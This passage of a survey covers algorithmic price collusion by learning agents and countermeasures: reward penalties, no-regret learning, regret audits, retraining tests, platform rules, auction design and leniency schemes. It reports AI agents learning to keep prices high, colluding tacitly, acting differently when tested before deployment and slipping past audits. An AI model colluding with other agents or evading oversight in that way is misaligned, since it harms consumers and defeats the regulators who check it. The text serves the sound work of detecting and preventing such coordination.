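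If the punisher instead behaved as if its rival always cooperated, it would lose at most R per round in profit and save at least λ · ε* in penalties. Punishing is therefore not worthwhile if λ is greater than R / ε*, which is 2.5 in the two-price game. If the method misclassifies up to a share α of the rival's actions in either group, ε* − 2α replaces ε*, so the penalty has to be stronger.

This result does not explain why CURB worked in the experiments. The proof requires a strength of at least R, because a total variation distance can't exceed 1. Payoffs in the main pricing experiment span a range of about 1, so the strengths of 0.2 and 0.5 that worked there were well below the requirement.

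The proof also assumes that the agent compares whole strategies, but a Q-learner compares individual prices. Once its behaviour has settled, it receives the same penalty whichever price it charges next, so the penalty doesn't change which price looks best. A Q-learner that has settled on a punishing strategy could therefore keep it however strong the penalty is. The penalty may work by disrupting learning before the agents settle.

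CURB's designers assume that Q-learners sustain high prices through punishment schemes, but *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* audited 1,024 trained pairs and found no such schemes. Undercutting for a single round was usually unprofitable, as in the original experiment. But a program that planned the best response to its partner's fixed strategy could have raised its profit by 17.5 per cent on average. When the trained programs faced a partner programmed to punish any undercut forever, 77 per cent of them undercut it within four rounds. CURB may still work on such programs, because it penalises any difference in how they respond to high and low prices, whether or not that difference amounts to a threat.

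The proofs cover only two agents. The designer also has to decide what counts as defection, and a bad choice could penalise ordinary competition. For example, if every seller's costs fall, a competitive seller will cut its price soon after its rival does, and CURB may treat this as retaliation. CURB may also miss slower punishments, because it looks only at how an agent responds to its rival's latest action. An agent that counts undercuts over 100 rounds might barely respond to any single one. The made-up experiences are meant to prevent coordination that doesn't rely on threats, but they aren't guaranteed to do so.

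### Penalising high prices

Penalising the price itself is simpler. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2024) simulates two competing platforms that each serve buyers and sellers and charge each group a separate price. The discount factor was 0.05, so all future rounds together counted for about a twentieth as much as the current one. The index was still about 0.3 when users did not care how many others joined their platform, and above 0.7 when they cared a lot.

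The researchers suggest that the platforms colluded so easily because they could signal to each other through many combinations of prices. Another possible explanation is asynchronous learning, meaning that the programs learned only from the prices they charged.

Their penalty applies when a platform charges more than the market average. For each of its two prices, the platform loses

ρ · (own price − average price)

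if the difference is positive, and nothing otherwise. In two markets where the index had been above 0.7, a penalty strength ρ of 0.2 in one and 0.3 in the other brought it down to about 0.3. Stronger penalties could push it below zero.

Two platforms that charge the same high price incur no penalty, because neither is above the average. In the two-price game, two sellers that both price high still earn 0.7 each, an undercutter still earns 1, and two that both price low still earn 0.3 each. Patient sellers can therefore sustain high prices through threats just as easily as before. The penalty lowers only the payoff from pricing high while the rival prices low, which falls below zero. This discourages a learner from being the first to raise its price, which may be why the penalty worked in the simulations.

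The right strength for the penalty depends on the market, and Chica and colleagues think it can work only if regulators enforce it. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, warn that overly harsh penalties could also discourage legitimate cooperation between agents.

### No-regret learning

A designer can also choose a learning rule that leaves agents indifferent to threats. Regret here compares an agent's earnings with those from always taking the same action. After T rounds, a seller's regret is

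max over p of [Σ u(p, q_t)] − Σ u(p_t, q_t),

where p_t is its own price in round t, q_t is its rival's, and u is its profit. A learning rule is no-regret if the average regret per round shrinks to zero over time, whatever the rival does.

This formula takes the rival's prices as given, so it leaves out any retaliation that a different price would have provoked. A seller that prices high only because it fears punishment therefore still has regret. In the two-price game, each round of high pricing adds 0.3 to a seller's regret, so the share of rounds in which a no-regret seller prices high must shrink toward zero as the game goes on.

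With more prices to choose from, this is no longer guaranteed. Suppose two sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to supply, and buyers pay up to 1 for it. The sellers always charge the same price, which varies from round to round. For any p between 0.37 and 1, the price is above p in a fraction 0.37 / p of rounds. The average price is then 0.74, and because the sellers split the sales equally, each earns 0.37 per round on average. A seller that always charged p instead would sell only when the other charged more, and would earn p · 0.37 / p = 0.37. No single price does better, so neither seller has any regret, although prices are far above the competitive level.

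No-swap-regret learning is a stricter standard that rules this out. A seller has swap regret if, in the rounds when it charged a particular price, a different price would have earned it more. In the example, whenever a seller charged 0.8, its rival also charged 0.8. The seller could have nearly doubled its profit in those rounds by charging slightly less, so it has swap regret.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina et al., 2024) cites earlier proofs that prices become competitive on average if both sellers have no swap regret. It also shows that ordinary no-regret learning is enough in this market if both sellers use a mean-based method, which chooses prices according to how well they would have done on average so far. Several common learning algorithms work this way. The paper notes that the result does not necessarily carry over to more complex markets.

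### When only one seller has no regret

These guarantees hold only if both sellers learn in the right way. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study a market in which one seller commits to a no-regret algorithm and the other then chooses its strategy. The second seller can keep prices high without reacting to the first.

The rival can't do this with a constant price, because the learner would undercut it. But if the rival draws its prices at random from the distribution in the last example, the learner earns 0.37 at any price between 0.37 and 1. A small adjustment to the odds then makes a price just below 1 slightly better than the rest, so the learner ends up charging that price. It sells only when the rival charges 1, which happens in 37 per cent of rounds, and the rival sells at a lower price in the other rounds. Each earns about 0.37, and buyers pay 0.74 on average.

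The second seller doesn't need to find this exact distribution. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if its strategy earns at least as much as random pricing, prices will be within a constant factor of the monopoly level. The constants in the proof are small, but their numerical results suggest that the second seller can achieve 0.74. If the first seller has no swap regret, the two strategies can form an equilibrium, in which neither seller gains by changing its strategy.

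Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, find that a single no-regret seller can have a much larger effect when there are many sellers. In their model, N pricing agents play an equilibrium of the repeated game. A person then replaces one agent and follows a no-regret strategy, while the other agents keep their strategies.

Suppose the no-regret seller now earns c per round on average. No fixed price p could have earned it noticeably more than c, so its rivals can all have charged more than p in at most about a share c / p of rounds. Adding this up over all possible prices shows that the average market price is at most about

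c · (1 + ln(1 / c)).

The original strategies were an equilibrium, so the seller can't gain by switching strategies. Total profit is at most 1, so if the sellers originally shared it equally, c is at most 1 / N. The average price is then at most about (1 + ln N) / N, which is 0.85 for two sellers, 0.33 for ten and 0.06 for a hundred. If profits were unequal, the bound still holds up to a constant factor, provided the no-regret seller originally earned no more than the median.

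In both papers, one no-regret seller does little to lower prices when there are only two sellers. In larger markets, one can be enough, but the price can stay close to 1 if the seller that switched to no-regret learning was the most profitable one, or if the other agents adapt to the switch. The other agents' original strategies had to limit what a seller could earn by switching, because otherwise switching would have been worthwhile. Once they treat the no-regret seller as a fixed part of the market, they no longer need that limit and can settle into a new equilibrium with high prices, however many sellers there are.

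Adding more no-regret sellers avoids both problems. Collina and colleagues prove that with M ≥ 2 no-regret sellers, the average price can't exceed about M / e^(M−1), whatever strategies the other sellers use. This bound is 0.74 for two no-regret sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

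## Auditing agents for coordination

A designer who has changed an agent's memory, randomness or reward still has to check whether it coordinates. An auditor can examine the reward the agent trained on, the policy it learned (what it would do in each situation), and the record of its actions. Regulators choose how much of this an auditor gets to see. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) describes levels of access ranging from all the code and training data to only part of the price history, and notes that firms want to keep their data and methods confidential.

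### Reading the reward

Some rewards make coordination the best choice even in a single round. Suppose a designer rewards each seller in the two-price game with its own profit plus a share w of its rival's. If the rival prices high, the seller gets 0.7(1 + w) for pricing high and 1 for undercutting. If the rival prices low, the seller gets w for pricing high and 0.3(1 + w) for pricing low. Either way, the high price is better once w exceeds 0.43. A team reward that counts both profits equally sets w to 1, so the sellers price high without needing any threat, and would still do so without memory or patience.

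Pay that depends on a peer's approval is also risky. Suppose each seller receives a bonus of 0.4 whenever its rival approves of its latest price. If the rival approves only of high prices, a seller that undercuts gains 0.3 but loses the 0.4 bonus. The rival loses nothing by withholding approval, and the seller loses the bonus in the same round, so the threat deters even agents that ignore the future. Two agents that grade each other's work pose a similar risk, since each can reward lenient grading by grading leniently in return.

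An auditor can find both problems by checking how the designer calculates the reward. But the policy may not be competitive even if the reward has neither problem. Calvano and colleagues rewarded each program only for its own profit, and the programs still learned to keep prices high. Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that the source code of such programs shows no intent to collude.

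### Measuring regret from sales records

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that uses only data from the agent's time in the market. They treat a seller as competitive if it does about as well as it could against the conditions it actually faced. The test measures calibrated regret, another name for the swap regret described earlier. Over T rounds, it is

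R = max over σ of (1/T) · Σ E[(σ(p) − c) · x_t(σ(p)) − (p − c) · x_t(p)].

Here c is the seller's cost per unit, x_t(p) is the quantity it would have sold at price p in round t, and E averages over the prices it might have drawn in that round. The rule σ replaces each price with another, for example by charging 5 whenever the seller would have charged 6. Calibrated regret is the extra profit per round the seller could have earned with the best such rule.

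Ordinary regret would again be too lenient, particularly if sellers know something about their buyers. In one of the paper's examples, a seller can recognise buyers who value both sellers' products at less than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, but it would have earned more by charging 0.60 instead of 0.66.

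The test doesn't penalise prices merely for moving together. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher on weekdays, so they can all charge more on those days without colluding.

For every round, the seller has to record the price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability its algorithm assigned to each available price. The auditor doesn't need the seller's code or its rivals' prices. The main difficulty is that nobody observes what the seller would have sold at other prices. The auditor estimates this by dividing the sales at the price charged by the probability of that price, and counting sales at all other prices as zero. If a seller charges a price in 5 per cent of rounds and sells one unit each time, the auditor counts 20 units in each of those rounds and none in the rest, which correctly averages to one unit per round.

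The auditor may know only a range for the seller's cost, and uses whichever cost in that range gives the lowest regret. It then adds a margin for error,

m = k · P · (1/q + 1) · √(2 ln(2k² / α) / T),

where k is the number of prices, P the highest price, q the smallest probability the seller gives to any price, and α the accepted chance of a wrong result. The seller passes if its estimated regret plus m is at most 2r, where r is the regret that the regulator tolerates. The test is reliable once m has fallen to r, which takes

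T = 2 ln(2k² / α) · (kP / r)² · (1/q + 1)²

rounds. From then on, a seller with regret of at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with the same probability.

### One seller that passes and one that fails

In the two-price game, switching from the high price to the low one gains 0.3 whatever the rival does. Suppose one seller prices high in 5 per cent of rounds, because it explores, and another prices high in 95 per cent. Let r and α both be 0.05, and use the highest profit, 1, for P. The formula then requires about 7.2 million rounds.

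| | Mostly prices low | Mostly prices high |
|---|---|---|
| Regret per round | 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 | 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 |
| Margin for error | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total (limit 0.10) | 0.065 | 0.335 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The test covers high prices whether the second seller charges them to avoid punishment, because it never learned to undercut, or because its vendor chose a high default price.

The amount of data required is a serious obstacle. After 100,000 rounds the margin would still be 0.42, so even a perfectly competitive seller would fail. A petrol station that changed its price ten times a day would need almost 2,000 years to reach 7.2 million rounds. The formula gives a number of rounds that is always enough, so a particular seller may need fewer. The first seller here would still need about 2.5 million.

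### What the 2025 version repairs

The original test requires sellers to charge every available price with some probability. A competitive seller may have good reasons not to, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement by measuring pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest regret consistent with the data.

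For a price the seller never charges, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much as at the next lower price it does charge. It couldn't have sold more, because raising a price never increases sales in the model. If the seller charges no lower price, the auditor assumes it would have sold the maximum possible amount. The remaining steps are the same as before.

Suppose a seller with no costs sells 0.6 units at a price of 0.50 and 0.4 units at 0.70, and never charges 0.60. The auditor assumes it would also have sold 0.6 units at 0.60, for a profit of 0.36, compared with the 0.30 it earned at 0.50 and the 0.28 it earned at 0.70. The seller may have been right to avoid 0.60, but it has to show this by trying that price or one close below it. In a market with two prices, a seller that always charged the low one would usually still fail the audit, because the auditor would have to assume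 it could have sold just as much at the high one.

The new version can also work without the seller's price probabilities if the seller's algorithm changes slowly, because the auditor can estimate them from how often the seller charged each price.

### A workable legal rule

US courts look for an express agreement partly because a judge can hardly order a firm to ignore how its rivals will react when it sets prices. Hartline argues that regulators could enforce a standard of low calibrated regret. Any seller can meet this standard regardless of what others do, known algorithms achieve it with a reasonable amount of computation, and sellers can keep their code secret and use whatever they know about demand.

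Hartline helped to develop the test, so this assessment is not independent. The rule would also catch a seller that charges too much out of ignorance. Hartline and colleagues reply that good pricing algorithms are readily available, so a seller has no legitimate business reason to use one that fails to optimise. But the rule also forbids a seller from keeping its price high because it expects rivals to respond to a cut, a practice that courts have so far treated as legal, so it would extend competition law considerably. The rule seems workable for online markets with millions of transactions, but not yet for most others.

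### Retraining one agent against fixed rivals

An auditor with access to the agents can test their policies directly, and Courthoud proposes doing this with the retraining experiment described earlier. If a program that relearns against a frozen rival finds a more profitable strategy, the auditor concludes that the pair was not competing. Retraining also raised profits when the programs could see each other's prices. As a control, Courthoud set the frozen program to charge the competitive price in every round, and the retrained program found nothing better than charging the same price.

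In a real market, a firm running this test would have to lose money while its program relearned, and all its rivals would have to stop learning in the meantime. Courthoud therefore tried a version that uses only one firm's past data. For each situation and price, the auditor looks up the most recent profit and what happened next, then works out the best strategy these records imply. In colluding pairs, this strategy's prices were more competitive than the program's, while in the control case the method found no improvement. The results were noisier than with real retraining, and when the programs had access to each other's prices, the new strategy did not earn significantly more than the old one.

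The retraining test works because learning programs coordinate imperfectly. It would miss textbook collusion. For example, if two patient sellers in the two-price game followed the strategy of permanent punishment, undercutting would be unprofitable, so a retrained seller would keep its price high and the pair would pass. The regret test would catch this pair because it ignores how rivals might respond.

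### Forcing a price cut

Forcing one seller to undercut the other would also expose that pair, because both prices would stay low afterwards. The result is harder to interpret with learned policies, as den Boer and colleagues' counterexample showed. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* adds several controls to the usual test.

One control is to force a price increase instead. In 960 of 1,024 pairs, the other program responded by cutting its price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, much as it did after an undercut. A punishment scheme may respond to any departure from the agreed price, so this result does not rule one out, but it makes retaliation against undercutting a less natural explanation. Another control uses tables of random numbers. Even pairs of these returned to their earlier prices 70 per cent of the time after a forced price change, compared with 99 per cent for trained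 pairs.

These programs usually lost money on a one-round undercut but could have gained from a planned deviation. An auditor who tested only the one-round undercut would therefore wrongly conclude that threats were keeping prices high.

Testing an agent with new partners can hide collusion entirely, because learned collusion often breaks down between agents that haven't interacted before. In one study, the collusion index fell from 0.669 with the usual partners to 0.134 with new ones.

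Other tests change the conditions instead of the price. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) proposes retraining agents with little memory and a very low discount factor to see whether prices fall. It also proposes switching trained agents to best responses one at a time. If the first agents to switch gain immediately but lose after the others respond, they may have been holding back to protect the arrangement. When demand changes from round to round, the effect of a single forced price cut is hard to interpret, so *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) runs each test a thousand times from the same level of demand and compares average profits with and without the cut.

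### High prices that pass, and audits that come too late

A seller can pass the regret test with high prices if the auditor overestimates its costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, which mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65 rather than the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Against a rival charging 0.65, the best price would be about 0.52 for a seller with a cost of 0.1, but 0.60 for a seller with a cost of about 0.26. In the simulated audit, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a regret limit of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible.

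The researchers suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in each market, and that outside vendors could be required to log the costs sellers enter. This brings back some of the case-by-case work the test was meant to avoid.

An audit must also cover every seller. In the market studied by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, one seller has no calibrated regret and would pass an audit, while its rival keeps prices high. The rival does have regret, so auditing it too would reveal the problem.

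Customers may have paid high prices for years by the time an auditor has enough data. Retraining and forced price cuts avoid this delay when they take place before deployment. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner propose attaching to each pricing algorithm a monitoring program that makes the combination satisfy a no-regret condition. The program would correct the behaviour as it happens instead of detecting it afterwards.

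An agent may behave differently when it is tested before deployment. Hartline and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and add that no laboratory can reproduce all the inputs a pricing program will meet in the market. The regret test avoids these problems by using data from real sales, and a regulator could require sellers to keep passing it. But the test covers only what happened, so a seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one passes if the competitive one runs. Results for a frozen policy may also stop applying once the agent learns more. Idowu and colleagues warn that developers could escape sanctions by releasing slightly modified agents, so an auditor would have to retest every new version.

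### Coordination or common training

Two agents built on the same model may act alike without responding to each other. This can hurt a third party even when each agent looks normal by itself. Suppose two bidders in an auction each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, and the seller receives the higher bid. The seller receives 0.67 on average if the bids are independent but only 0.50 if they are always identical, even though each bidder's own bids follow the same distribution in both cases.

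Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that tests that examine one agent's bids or prices at a time can't detect such matching, however much data they use. They also find that a regret test may not detect it if honest bids contain as much unexplained variation.

Researchers tested whether common training produces this pattern by having 20 language models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions, each model under three prompts. After they removed the variation in bids that each order's features could explain, the bids of two agents based on the same model had an average correlation of 0.053, and the bids of agents based on different models had almost none. The correlation disappeared as the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random.

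An effect this small would be impossible to spot in the real market studied, where companies bid to add blocks of transactions to the Ethereum blockchain. Many bidders' unexplained bids were closely correlated, even after pairs that seemed to belong to the same operator were removed. To keep false flags to 5 per cent of the remaining pairs, a test would have to ignore correlations below a threshold of between 0.50 and 0.81, and collecting more bids did not lower that threshold. At a correlation of 0.50, a group of five bidders could take about 4.6 per cent of the sellers' revenue without being flagged. The most suspicious-looking pairs, with correlations of up to 0.99, were identities lawfully run by a single company.

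An auditor who controls the agents can sometimes distinguish retaliation from shared training by changing one agent's price and watching the other. An agent that retaliates will respond once it sees the change, while one that merely shares the other's training may not. But two copies with the same high default price won't respond, even though their customers pay too much.

Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market rather than try to tell conspiracy from shared origin. In one day of the Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators. Counting operators instead of identities raised a standard index of market concentration, which is 1 for a monopoly, from 0.07 to 0.23.

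## Designing the rules agents play under

The penalty in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* changes how an agent learns but leaves the market as it is. A platform that doesn't own the agents can instead choose rules that make coordination unprofitable, without changing the agents. Economists call this mechanism design.

In the two-price game with a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that undercuts gains 0.3 once and loses 7.6 to permanent punishment. To make undercutting worthwhile for agents this patient, a platform could pay a one-off bonus that raises the gain above 7.6, or it could protect the undercutter from most of the punishment.

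### Showing customers the cheapest seller

Online platforms decide which products their customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies two rules for this choice. Under the simpler rule, price-directed prominence, the platform shows customers only the sellers with the lowest prices in the current round. If it shows just one seller, and the sellers care only about that round, they undercut each other until the price equals cost.

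Patient sellers can defeat this rule. Suppose n sellers all charge the monopoly price and the platform picks one of them at random to display. Each earns 1/n of the monopoly profit on average. An undercutter takes the whole monopoly profit for one round, and nothing afterwards if the others respond by pricing at cost. Undercutting therefore doesn't pay if

(1 / n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers can sustain a cartel with a discount factor of only 0.5, and up to 20 can at 0.95. The rule makes undercutting more tempting but also makes the punishment for it harsher, because a seller that customers can't see earns nothing.

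Showing customers fewer products can even leave them worse off. A cartel with fewer products on display charges somewhat less, because its products take fewer sales from each other, but Johnson and colleagues prove that under full collusion the lower prices never make up for the loss of choice.

Their second rule, dynamic price-directed prominence, also uses past prices. The platform displays the cheapest seller, which then keeps its place as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a fixed margin. This gives a seller that undercuts its rivals some protection against retaliation.

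In the main simulated market, supplying the product costs 1. A seller displayed alone earns the most, about 0.55 per round, by charging 1.80. Two sellers that both charge 1.80 earn half of that on average, or 0.276 each. Suppose the margin is 0.30 and one of them cuts its price to 1.79. It immediately earns almost 0.55, and it can then drop to 1.30 and stay there, because a rival would have to charge less than cost to displace it. At 1.30 it earns 0.283 per round, still more than the 0.276 it earned by cooperating. Undercutting is therefore more profitable than cooperating, however patient the sellers are.

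Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on pairs of Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.95. They applied each rule to a share of customers and let the rest see both products. The table shows the changes compared with no rule. Consumer surplus is what customers were willing to pay minus what they paid.

| Rule | Distinct products: price | Distinct products: consumer surplus | Close substitutes: price | Close substitutes: consumer surplus |
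|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prices only, all customers | −7% | −7% | −8% | +35% |
| With price history, best share of customers | −18% | +25% | −15% | +75% |

The history rule worked best when it applied to 96 per cent of customers for distinct products and 99 per cent for close substitutes. When the platform applied it to everyone, prices jumped back up, probably because a seller without customers earns nothing over a wide range of prices, so its program can't learn whether to raise or lower its price. Results improved when the programs could also observe which seller held the protected place. Consumer surplus then rose by up to 50 per cent for distinct products, and prices no longer jumped when the rule covered everyone.

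These gains depend on how the programs learn. Johnson and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, with 70 per cent of customers under the rule. For distinct products, the simple rule helped customers in 13 per cent of combinations and the history rule in 68 per cent. With three sellers, the figures were 0 and 98 per cent. Increasing the margin beyond a certain point reduced the benefit, although in theory a larger margin should do no harm. In the version published in 2023, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest also conclude that a platform may have to use past behaviour and favour some sellers over others. Such rules stop the algorithms from taking turns and splitting the profit.

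A platform that takes a share of sales revenue may not want lower prices, because they reduce its income unless they attract more customers. For distinct products under the history rule, each 1 per cent rise in consumer surplus would have to bring in 2 per cent more customers for the platform to break even. For close substitutes, 0.3 per cent would be enough.

### Letting the platform learn its own rule

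In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) let a learning program design the platform's rule. The platform sets a price threshold in each round and hides every seller that charges more. In theory, a threshold just above cost is close to ideal, because all sellers then price below it and customers can still choose among all of them.

A rule's effect shows only after the sellers have adapted to it, so the platform's program learned in episodes. In each episode, it applied a rule for 50,000 rounds without reward while the sellers, two Q-learners, adjusted their prices. For the next 30 rounds, its reward was the consumer surplus. The sellers then started learning again under a revised rule.

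The learned rules beat both of Johnson and colleagues' rules. At the end of training, the platform displayed both sellers, and both charged the lowest price above cost. The result was just as good when the platform's program had no access to the sellers' tables of estimates. When the program collected a reward in every round, while the sellers were still adapting, it did no better than the history rule.

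A fixed threshold is in effect a price cap, so it works only if the platform estimates costs correctly. Brero and colleagues trained their rules with a cost of 1 and then raised it to 1.38 and 1.67. The fixed threshold hid every seller, and consumer surplus fell to zero. A threshold that varied with the posted prices did much better if the sellers had charged random prices in 40 per cent of the reward rounds during training. It admitted higher prices when costs were higher and still prevented most collusion at the original cost.

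The experiments had only two sellers and five prices, to keep the computation manageable. A learned rule can also backfire. Brero and colleagues mention that when Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin tried having a learning program regulate a simulated electricity market, welfare ended up lower than it had been under collusion.

### Auctions for programs that learn

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) compares two kinds of auction used to sell online advertising. The highest bidder wins in both, but pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

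Two Q-learners bid against each other in either first-price or second-price auctions for an item worth 1 to each of them. They could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They had no memory of past bids and saw only whether they had won and what they had earned. If each auction were the only one, both would bid 0.95 in either format. After a million auctions, average revenue was 0.95 in the second-price format but only 0.24 in the first-price format.

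The difference comes from whether the winner has a reason to lower its bid. Suppose both programs bid 0.30 and one tries 0.60. In a second-price auction, it wins and pays 0.30, as it would with any bid above 0.30, so it has no reason to bid less. In a first-price auction, it pays 0.60 and soon learns that 0.35 would also have won. Each program keeps trying to bid one step above the other, so when one experiments with a low bid, the other lowers its bid too. Once both are bidding low again, they earn more, and their estimates of what those bids earn recover.

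Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations. Restricting the programs to small experiments made little difference. Starting them at low bids didn't lead to lasting collusion in the second-price auction, provided they explored enough. But when the researchers pushed the programs to explore low bids, collusion also appeared in second-price auctions, which supports their own explanation.

The theory of threats would not have predicted this result. Patient bidders who learn only who won can take turns winning at low prices, and Banchio and Skrzypacz's analysis suggests that this is easier in second-price auctions. A designer who expects bidders to plan ahead might therefore choose a first-price auction, where these simple learners collude.

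Deciding what to tell bidders involves a similar conflict. When the first-price auction revealed the lowest bid that would have won, the programs could use the synchronous learning described earlier, and bids rose to nearly the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information when it switched its display advertising auctions to the first-price format in 2019. But the same information also lets patient bidders see when another bidder has stopped coordinating. Idowu and colleagues instead recommend delaying or aggregating the feedback AI agents receive about competitors.

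The size of the revenue gap may also be specific to this experiment. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) links the low revenue to particular implementations of Q-learning in which both bidders use the same algorithm.

Raising advertising bids may not help the final customer either. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies sellers whose programs choose both prices and advertising bids. When searching takes customers a lot of effort, the programs can learn to bid less for advertising, and the saving leads to prices below the competitive level. Data from Amazon fit this prediction. A platform that made its advertising auctions more competitive could therefore raise the prices its customers pay.

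### Rewarding the first to confess

Competition authorities use leniency to turn cartel members against each other. The first member to report the cartel escapes punishment. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion, but MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which the first agent to deviate and hand over its logs would keep its reward, and later reports would earn less.

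Immunity is worth little to an agent that doesn't expect anyone to catch it. Two sellers that keep prices high in the two-price game each gain 0.4 per round over competition, which is worth 8 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. Suppose an investigation will expose them with probability q, which would end the high prices and cost each a fine of 20. If the other seller stays silent, silence is worth

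8(1 − q) − 20q.

Confessing with immunity is worth 0, so it is better than staying silent only if q is above 0.29. A seller that expects the other to confess will want to confess first at any q. Immunity can thus start a race to confess, but both sellers staying silent remains an equilibrium unless detection is fairly likely. A bounty of more than 8 would make confessing worthwhile even without an investigation.

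Large bounties encourage abuse. Two agents could take turns colluding and reporting, and they would gain whenever the bounty plus their profit from the high prices exceeded the fine. An agent could also report innocent competitors. Idowu and colleagues add that colluders may learn to punish informers.

Agents that coordinate tacitly may also have nothing to confess. A Q-learner's table of estimates, for example, may contain nothing that represents the fact that it is colluding. Idowu and colleagues therefore also suggest separate whistleblower agents that earn rewards only for detecting coordination, though somebody would still have to verify their reports.

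### Protecting the seller that undercuts

Banerjee (2023), in *Combating Algorithmic Collusion*, proposes a rule for when one seller cuts its price and others cut theirs in a later round. From then on, without requiring a confession, the platform tops up the first seller's revenue to what that seller earned when it cut its price.

In the two-price game, the first seller to undercut earns 1. Once its rival also prices low, its profit from sales falls to 0.3, but the platform adds 0.7 in every round, keeping its total at 1. Undercutting is then worth 1 / (1 − δ) and cooperating only 0.7 / (1 − δ), so undercutting is more profitable at any discount factor. Each seller wants to be first, so both price low at once. Neither has then undercut the other, so the platform pays nothing.

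When sellers have more prices to choose from and real production costs, a seller with guaranteed revenue would prefer to sell one unit and collect the rest of the guarantee from the platform. Banerjee's rule therefore requires the seller to keep its price within the range its punishers charged in the previous round. The seller also may not sell more than it did when it first cut its price.

Banerjee proves that if sellers follow any of a broad class of cartel strategies with punishments of limited length, the only equilibrium is competitive, and the platform pays no top-ups in it. The platform doesn't need to know the sellers' costs, their patience or whether a cartel exists. But it must commit to the top-ups in advance, because it has no reason to pay once a seller has undercut.

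In simulations the rule had about half the effect the theory predicts. Pairs of Q-learners first settled at an average price of 1.69, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. After Banerjee switched the rule on and let them learn under it, they settled at 1.59, which cut the markup over the competitive price by 47 per cent. The platform never paid a top-up. Of 128 runs, these averages leave out 16 in which prices cycled and 4 in which they did not settle. The simulated rule also guaranteed profit instead of revenue, so the platform did need an estimate of costs. When that estimate was 10 per cent too low or 25 per cent too high, the markup fell by only a little over a quarter.

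Sellers could try to collect top-ups by staging two tiny price cuts and sharing the money. Banerjee replies that the seller receiving the top-ups would keep them, because no court would enforce an illegal agreement to share. This reply is weak against tacit coordination, which doesn't rely on courts. Patient sellers could take turns cutting first.

As with the CURB penalty, ordinary price cuts after a fall in costs could look like retaliation, and the platform would then owe top-ups. Where there are several platforms, sellers can punish an undercutter on one that offers no protection. Banerjee suggests that platforms adopt the rule jointly or that regulators impose it.

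A later version of the work, *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, protects a seller that undercuts its rival by guaranteeing it customers instead of money. A seller that cuts its price far enough below recent levels secures half the demand for five rounds. The contract price can follow an index of input costs to account for falling costs. Pairs of deep Q-networks trained under this rule charged 1.565 on average, compared with 1.646 without it, which closed 47 per cent of the gap to the competitive price. When one seller's costs were 20 per cent higher than the other's, the rule closed 36 per cent of the gap.

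This version also tested why prices fell. Forcing a seller to make a qualifying cut from a high price lowered its discounted profit by 0.25 on average without the rule, but raised it by 0.57 with the rule. The protected contracts were active in only 10 of 100 ordinary runs, so they can't have lowered the average price much by themselves. The programs learned to price differently because undercutting had become safer. Safer undercutting would not affect two copies of a program with a fixed high default price.

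### A supervisor who may side with the agent

All these rules assume that whoever enforces them can see prices or bids. But the principal, the party everyone is meant to work for, often can't see what matters and relies on a supervisor's report, which gives the agent a reason to win over the supervisor.

Jean Tirole set out the standard model of collusion between a supervisor and an agent in 1986. The agent's output depends on its effort and its productivity, but the principal sees only the output. A highly productive agent can therefore pass as a less productive one, make little effort and still get paid well. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the agent's productivity and sometimes learns nothing. It can hide the proof but can't forge it, and the agent can make a side deal to pay the supervisor for its silence.

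A deal between the supervisor and the agent to hide proof from the principal is attractive only when the proof shows that the agent is highly productive. If it shows that the agent is less productive, the agent wants the principal to see it. The principal therefore has to reward the supervisor specifically for reports that hurt the agent.

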